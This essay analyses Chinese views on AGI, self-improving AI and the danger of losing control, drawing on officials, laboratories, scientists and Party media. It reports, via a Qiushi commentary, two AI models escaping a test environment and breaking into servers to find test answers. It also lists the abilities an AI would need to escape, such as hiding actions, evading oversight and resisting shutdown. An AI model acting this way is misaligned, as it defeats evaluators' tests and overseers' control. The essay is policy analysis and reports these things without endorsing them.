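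Li (2026) writes in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November, Tang Jie was describing recursive self-improvement as a critical pathway to AGI that would also create new risks for human oversight. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

Chinese companies were still doing less than they aspired to. 雷峰网's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* concluded in October that they were all using AI to improve the systems that build models, but that none dared to let it alter a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned.

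This sequence suggests that Chinese companies automated their research because the tools had become good enough, and then adopted a vocabulary that American laboratories had made familiar. The absence of that vocabulary from Chinese documents in 2025 was therefore poor evidence that nobody in China was automating research.

### Three explanations for the difference

Afra Wang attributes the faith gap to China's instrumentalist technology culture, which treats technology as something people use, whereas Silicon Valley often sees it as a force with a direction of its own. This explanation fits the officials well. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans fit every new development into a story about whether AGI is close, while China's leaders look at the evidence without that conclusion in mind. But the main evidence for the instrumental view is that people talk about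 AI in practical terms, which is what the view is supposed to explain. It also fits badly with the views of Liang and Yang, who grew up in the same culture as the officials. And at least one Chinese sceptic, the investor Allen Zhu, softened his view when the technology improved. He had called believers in AGI "delusional", but said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

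A shortage of computing power might explain why the embodied route is popular. Alibaba's three-year plan came to about $17 billion a year. Brookings puts the combined spending plans of four American companies for 2026 at $650 billion, which averages about nine times Alibaba's annual figure per company. If AGI depends mainly on chips, Chinese companies are likely to lose, so they have a motive to favour a theory in which robots and factories matter more. Qian thinks this motive and sincere conviction developed together.

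But Zhang Bo was working on embodied AI decades before the American export controls, so the shortage can't have created the theory. DeepSeek also counts against this explanation. Liang said the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and was 12 to 18 months behind the United States, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). He still believes that bigger models are better, and says DeepSeek's models aren't bigger because it can't afford it. The shortage has limited what he can build but hasn't changed his theory of how to reach AGI.

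Fear of the government is a third possibility. In 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, gave a speech criticising China's financial regulators. The authorities then stopped the stock-market flotation of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which would have been the largest in history. Over the next two years they fined the taxi company Didi $1.2 billion and wrecked the private tutoring industry almost overnight. Wang Xing of Meituan got into trouble for posting a Tang dynasty poem. Afra Wang argues that founders learned to avoid grand visions and talk about compliance instead.

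If the crackdown had made companies cautious about discussing AGI, they should have spoken more freely once it ended. Xi met Liang and other founders in early 2025, which ChinaTalk's sceptic took as a sign that the crackdown was over, and Alibaba's Wu gave his speech that September. This timing fits Alibaba, which had the most reason to be careful, but not the start-ups, since Liang was already calling AGI his destination in 2024.

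If people were hiding a belief in AGI, they should have revealed it in private conversations. Liang described the same goal to investors as he had to the public, only in more detail. The founders and researchers whom Afra Wang met in China in the summer of 2025 admitted in private that they were still watching Silicon Valley for the next breakthrough to copy. The engineer H, in *Topology of "China AI"*, also saw little belief in AGI around him. Caution probably delayed some speeches, but there is no sign that it concealed a large number of believers.

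### "Smart enough to do human work"

After talking to people at Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues reported that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", and don't expect it to be conscious or godlike. Graylin's group thinks Americans use the term differently, which may cause misunderstandings. Yet OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by the work it can do, and doesn't mention consciousness or godlike powers.

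The plain definition also has large consequences, because a machine that could do all human work could do AI research, and Good's argument would then apply to it. Someone could accept the definition without having thought that far, but Liang, Wu and Tang have. Liang, for example, describes the singularity as the point at which a model develops its successor. The three seem to hold much the same belief as their American counterparts, and Wu's language is no plainer than theirs.

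For other people in Chinese laboratories, the difference may be real. Graylin and colleagues say these people regard AGI as one long-term goal among several. Chan finds that Chinese technology leaders don't give the very short timelines common in America. In 2025, a senior DeepSeek researcher warned that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years. A person who expects machines to do most jobs by 2040, and expects other countries to catch up with whichever country gets there first, can believe in AGI without thinking that the next few years will decide the future of humanity.

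## How China views the danger of losing control of AI

Chinese founders who expect AI to build its own successors share Silicon Valley's optimism, but in September 2026 the fear that people could lose control of such systems looked much more American. Early that month, China's *Global Times* relayed an American report that three Anthropic researchers thought out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade, according to Cowhig (2026) in the translation blog *2026*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Beijing rejected the alarm as "fearmongering", Catherine Thorbecke reported in The Straits Times (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026).

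### The case that the fear is Western

Lily Kuo's report from Beijing, which The Straits Times republished with its line about "remote and distinctly Western" warnings, describes computer scientists in Silicon Valley lying awake over an AI that nobody can stop from launching a drone war or setting off a nuclear bomb. In her account, the authorities in Beijing could simply pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest whoever was responsible.

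On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI's dangers that didn't mention human extinction. Chen worried most that deepfakes and influence operations could ruin social stability, and secondly about cyberattacks that harvest sensitive data. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) says the essay warns of an immediate risk to the Party's grip on power. But a security minister's job is to protect the Party, so Chen might have put political stability first even if he also feared superintelligence.

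According to an AI-generated summary that The Straits Times attached to Kuo's report, part of the difference is cultural: Chinese people see AI as part of nature and don't share the West's apocalyptic outlook. The first claim resembles Japanese techno-animism, and researchers would have to test it in the same way, by comparing people within the country. The second is too simple, because China has had apocalyptic movements too. In 184, Daoist rebels called the Yellow Turbans proclaimed that the old heaven had died and a new one was about to begin. Much later, White Lotus sects awaited a Buddha who would come amid disasters at the end of the age.

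Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, looks to more recent history, in which China has treated science as a way to develop the country and build the state. In 1984, for example, Beijing decorated a new underground station with murals of Chinese inventions, including gunpowder and the compass. This history explains why officials would have high hopes for AI, but it doesn't explain why they would feel safe from it.

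Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the Party's need to keep control. China's government already controls which websites people can visit, which gives it some grounds for thinking it can manage AI too.

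Chinese officials also have reason to suspect American motives, and one who expects superintelligence could still think the proposal to slow down was a trick. If both countries slowed down together, America would keep its lead. Anthropic, whose chief executive proposed the slowdown, also wants tighter limits on selling chips to China.

Donald Trump made the suspicion easier to hold. On 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, he refused to put "brakes" on AI and said he would rather not work with China on it because "we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also compared fears about AI to climate change and other supposed hoaxes. He was therefore at least as dismissive as Beijing, which weakens the claim that the fear is Western.

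### Warnings from Chinese scientists

Chinese scientists had been discussing AI's risks for a decade by 2025, as the essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* shows by following three prominent figures. That year an American defence analyst, Thomas Mahnken, told Congress he suspected that China had "no parallel conversation" about those risks.

In 2015 Huang Tiejun of Peking University wrote that machines could match or surpass the human brain and then improve themselves. He hoped this "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but thought it remained to be seen "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI. They named three sources of risk: models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". According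 to the essay, the paper is muddled because it uses "consciousness" sometimes for a useful ability to learn and sometimes for the quality that makes AI evade control.

Zhang Bo, the pioneer of embodied AI, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of robots, though they had expected this to happen only once robots became about as clever as humans. He was thinking of neural networks that behave unpredictably and of deepfake fraud. But he has also said that if machines become more intelligent than people, "we will lose control over them".

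In 2023 Huang signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Zeng Yi, who ran the 2021 survey on strong AI, signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, as did Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University. That October, Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor who won the Turing Award in computing, founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio. Tsinghua's news report on the dialogues (2026) lists five meetings, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

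At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This rule would stop an intelligence explosion from starting by accident. In London in April 2026, they focused on people misusing AI and warned that groups with little technical skill could have some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year.

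The most striking statement was Zeng's in February 2026, because it appeared in the Party's main newspaper, 人民日报 (2026). He told the paper that the usual way of training AI, in which people rate its answers, would probably not work on a superintelligence. Such a system might be self-aware, so he thought it would be safer for it to develop its own empathy and moral intuition than for people only to give it rules. He wanted an international body with real powers, and would rather slow down slightly than lead humanity into a danger it couldn't escape. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran the interview in English under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The interview came seven months before Amodei's call for a slowdown. In July Zeng told a forum in Beijing that the risk of AI causing human extinction had always existed, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

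These scientists show that the fear isn't confined to the West, but their ideas are closely connected to Western ones. The three risks in the 2021 paper roughly match categories that Western researchers had already proposed. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance as fast as capability, along a 45-degree line on a graph. He introduced the idea soon after METR, an American group that tests AI systems, published a similar graph. Half the founders of the International Dialogues work in North America.

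Huang also shares California's hopes for AGI. He has described its "core mission" as guarding and expanding human civilisation. It would carry civilisation into space while people watched over the Earth. But he expects AGI around 2045, so his outlook is much less urgent.

### Official documents and the *Qiushi* article

Chinese officials usually mention loss of control as one item in a long list of risks. In October 2023 the government's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI always to remain under human control. A safety framework from a national standards committee was more specific in September 2024, listing the risk that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from people.

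Xi asked four questions when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and the first was how people should get along with machines that begin to think. He wanted AI to be a trusted tool, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency plans, according to Xinhua's commentary on the speech (2026). Xi also compared AI to a fast horse that must run steadily. *Qiushi*'s online commentator (2026) explained the comparison, giving biased algorithms, filter bubbles and misused data as examples of danger.

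A week later, *Qiushi*'s website published a much more alarming commentary, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), about who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, looking for material about the test. Zhong compares them to a candidate who climbs out of an exam hall to find the answers in the teacher's desk.

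To explain why a machine would do this without malice, Zhong borrows Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would use more and more land and energy to make them, until nothing else was left on Earth. Zhong concludes that loss of control is increasingly recognised as a real risk, and blames lax American policy for the July break-in. A Party commentator can thus distrust the United States, accept Bostrom's argument about AI, and use that argument to criticise American policy.

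Other Party publications took different views that summer. In a June contribution to *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), Yang Jianlei described AI, in line with Marxist theory, as an instrument of production with no consciousness or will of its own. Yang thought panic about machines replacing people came from misunderstanding the technology and could lead to strategic mistakes. In *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026), published in a provincial Party magazine in August, Tang Shiqi asked whether people could stay in charge of something cleverer than themselves. Tang, a dean at Peking University, expects AI to reflect human deceit, hatred and war, and thinks relations with it will be dangerous until people treat each other better.

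In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article didn't call for a slowdown, so it may reflect only the journal's own view and not a change in policy.

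Both readings can be right. The argument wasn't new to Chinese readers, since *People's Daily* had printed Zeng's version in February. But Zeng was a scientist giving an opinion, whereas the Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to officials. An official who mentions extinction in a meeting can now cite *Qiushi*, which makes the subject respectable without committing the government to do anything.

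Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, a few days after the article came out. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. According to ChinaTechNews, the two governments had already agreed in September to set up a formal dialogue on AI. This was a bigger change for the United States than for China, because Trump had rejected cooperation less than two months before the meeting. Part of the military agreement dated from 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

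### How to read public statements

Chinese experts rarely contradict the Party line in public, and some repeat messages they have been told to promote. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that they have considerable freedom while the leadership hasn't made up its mind, so what they choose to talk about then reveals something about what they think. The timing of a statement therefore matters. Suppose that before there was a line on loss of control, 40% of scientists who feared it would have said so, compared with 5% of those who didn't. A warning would multiply the odds that the speaker was sincere by

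40 / 5 = 8

If the leadership takes up the subject and the figures rise to 80% and 40%, the same warning only doubles the odds that its author believes it. By this reasoning, Huang's 2015 article and Zhang Bo's 2022 speech are better evidence of personal belief than anything a professor wrote after Xi's speech in July 2026, though the later statements are better evidence of what the Party wants people to hear.

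Some foreigners suspect that Chinese warnings are insincere and meant to make rivals slow down. This is unlikely, according to the essay, because most of the statements it cites were made in Chinese, on Chinese websites or at events with only Chinese audiences. The essay gives more weight to two other motives: scientists may want to join a global class of farsighted experts, and some have money at stake. Zhang Bo, for example, is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security.

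Safety research is harder to fake than public statements of concern. Zhou's laboratory does some of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous abilities. Huang has said that the answer to a sharper spear is a stronger shield, but the Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, hasn't produced much safety research.

Silence is also ambiguous, because *Qiushi*'s article gives scientists who think talk of extinction is nonsense a reason not to say so. Yang Qingfeng's *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (2026) mentions Chinese scholars who dismiss superintelligence as a new sales pitch or a form of entertainment. Such scholars may publish these views less often, even if none of them changes their mind.

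### Who loses control, and of what

The American and Chinese accounts differ in ways that a single question about extinction would miss:

| Question | American laboratories and safety researchers | Chinese officials and Party writers | Zeng and like-minded scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses control? | The developers, then humanity | The Party and the state; in some writing, humanity | Humanity |
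| Control of what? | AI that hides its actions and resists shutdown | Public opinion, data, AI agents and the systems they run | A superintelligence, perhaps self-aware |
| What should people do? | Test and align systems, and slow down if necessary | Keep developing AI, with monitoring and emergency plans | Build a strong international body, and go a little slower |

The second row needs explanation. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to do much better before it could escape: plan over long periods, hide what it is doing, evade oversight, get into real-world systems and resist being shut down. Chinese accounts focus more on the point at which software begins to act on the physical world. Li Dehao, who heads a research institute in Guangdong, told the overseas edition of *People's Daily* (2026) that robots had given AI hands and feet, which changed the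 nature of the risk. This focus may follow from the Chinese interest in embodied AI.

Chinese and Western accounts have also moved closer together. In the same newspaper, the Beijing professor Zhu Konglin wrote that AI must always serve people and never dominate them, a red line few people in Berkeley would dispute. The clearest remaining disagreement is over what to do about the danger. Even *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival didn't lead to a call to slow AI development.

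### Belief in the danger and confidence in the state

Someone can be calm about losing control of AI for either of two reasons, because

P(disaster) = P(AI escapes its developers' control) × P(nobody stops it, if it does)

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco and an official in Beijing both put the first probability at 20%. If the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody would stop the AI and the official thinks there is a 5% chance, the engineer's estimate of disaster is 10% and the official's is 1%. Their estimates differ only because the official is more confident that the state would stop the AI.

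Most of the official evidence fits this pattern. The standards committee described an AI that seizes power, Zhong accepted the paperclip argument, and Xi asked for early warning and emergency plans, measures that would be pointless if AI couldn't escape. Yang Jianlei is an exception, because Yang sees AI as a tool without a will of its own, which would have no reason to escape. Chinese scientists who have warned of the danger don't fit the pattern either. Zeng doubts that any one country can make superintelligence safe, and researchers educated in Asia consider extinction at least as likely as their Western colleagues do.

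The laboratories, for their part, may be calm because they expect somebody else to solve the problem first, even if they believe it is serious. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers and think they can build on American work on alignment and security.

It is harder to tell how confident officials are, because a Chinese minister could not easily write that the Party would be unable to control something, whatever they believed in private. Chen's essay suggests that at least one senior official doesn't take the Party's control for granted, though he was worried about what people would do with AI.

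Pulling the plug is a reasonable plan for today's systems, which the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The plan becomes harder to carry out as China's other AI policies succeed. Yu Zhuo, a dean at a vocational university in Shandong, told 齐鲁晚报's *果然财经｜军事领域风险首当其冲！人类离AI失控还有多远？* (2026) that people had in effect already handed smart cities and smart roads over to AI. The more a city depends on such systems, the more harm a blackout would do, and the longer officials would hesitate to cause one. Chinese laboratories have also given away many of their models, so copies run on computers abroad that officials in Beijing cannot switch off.
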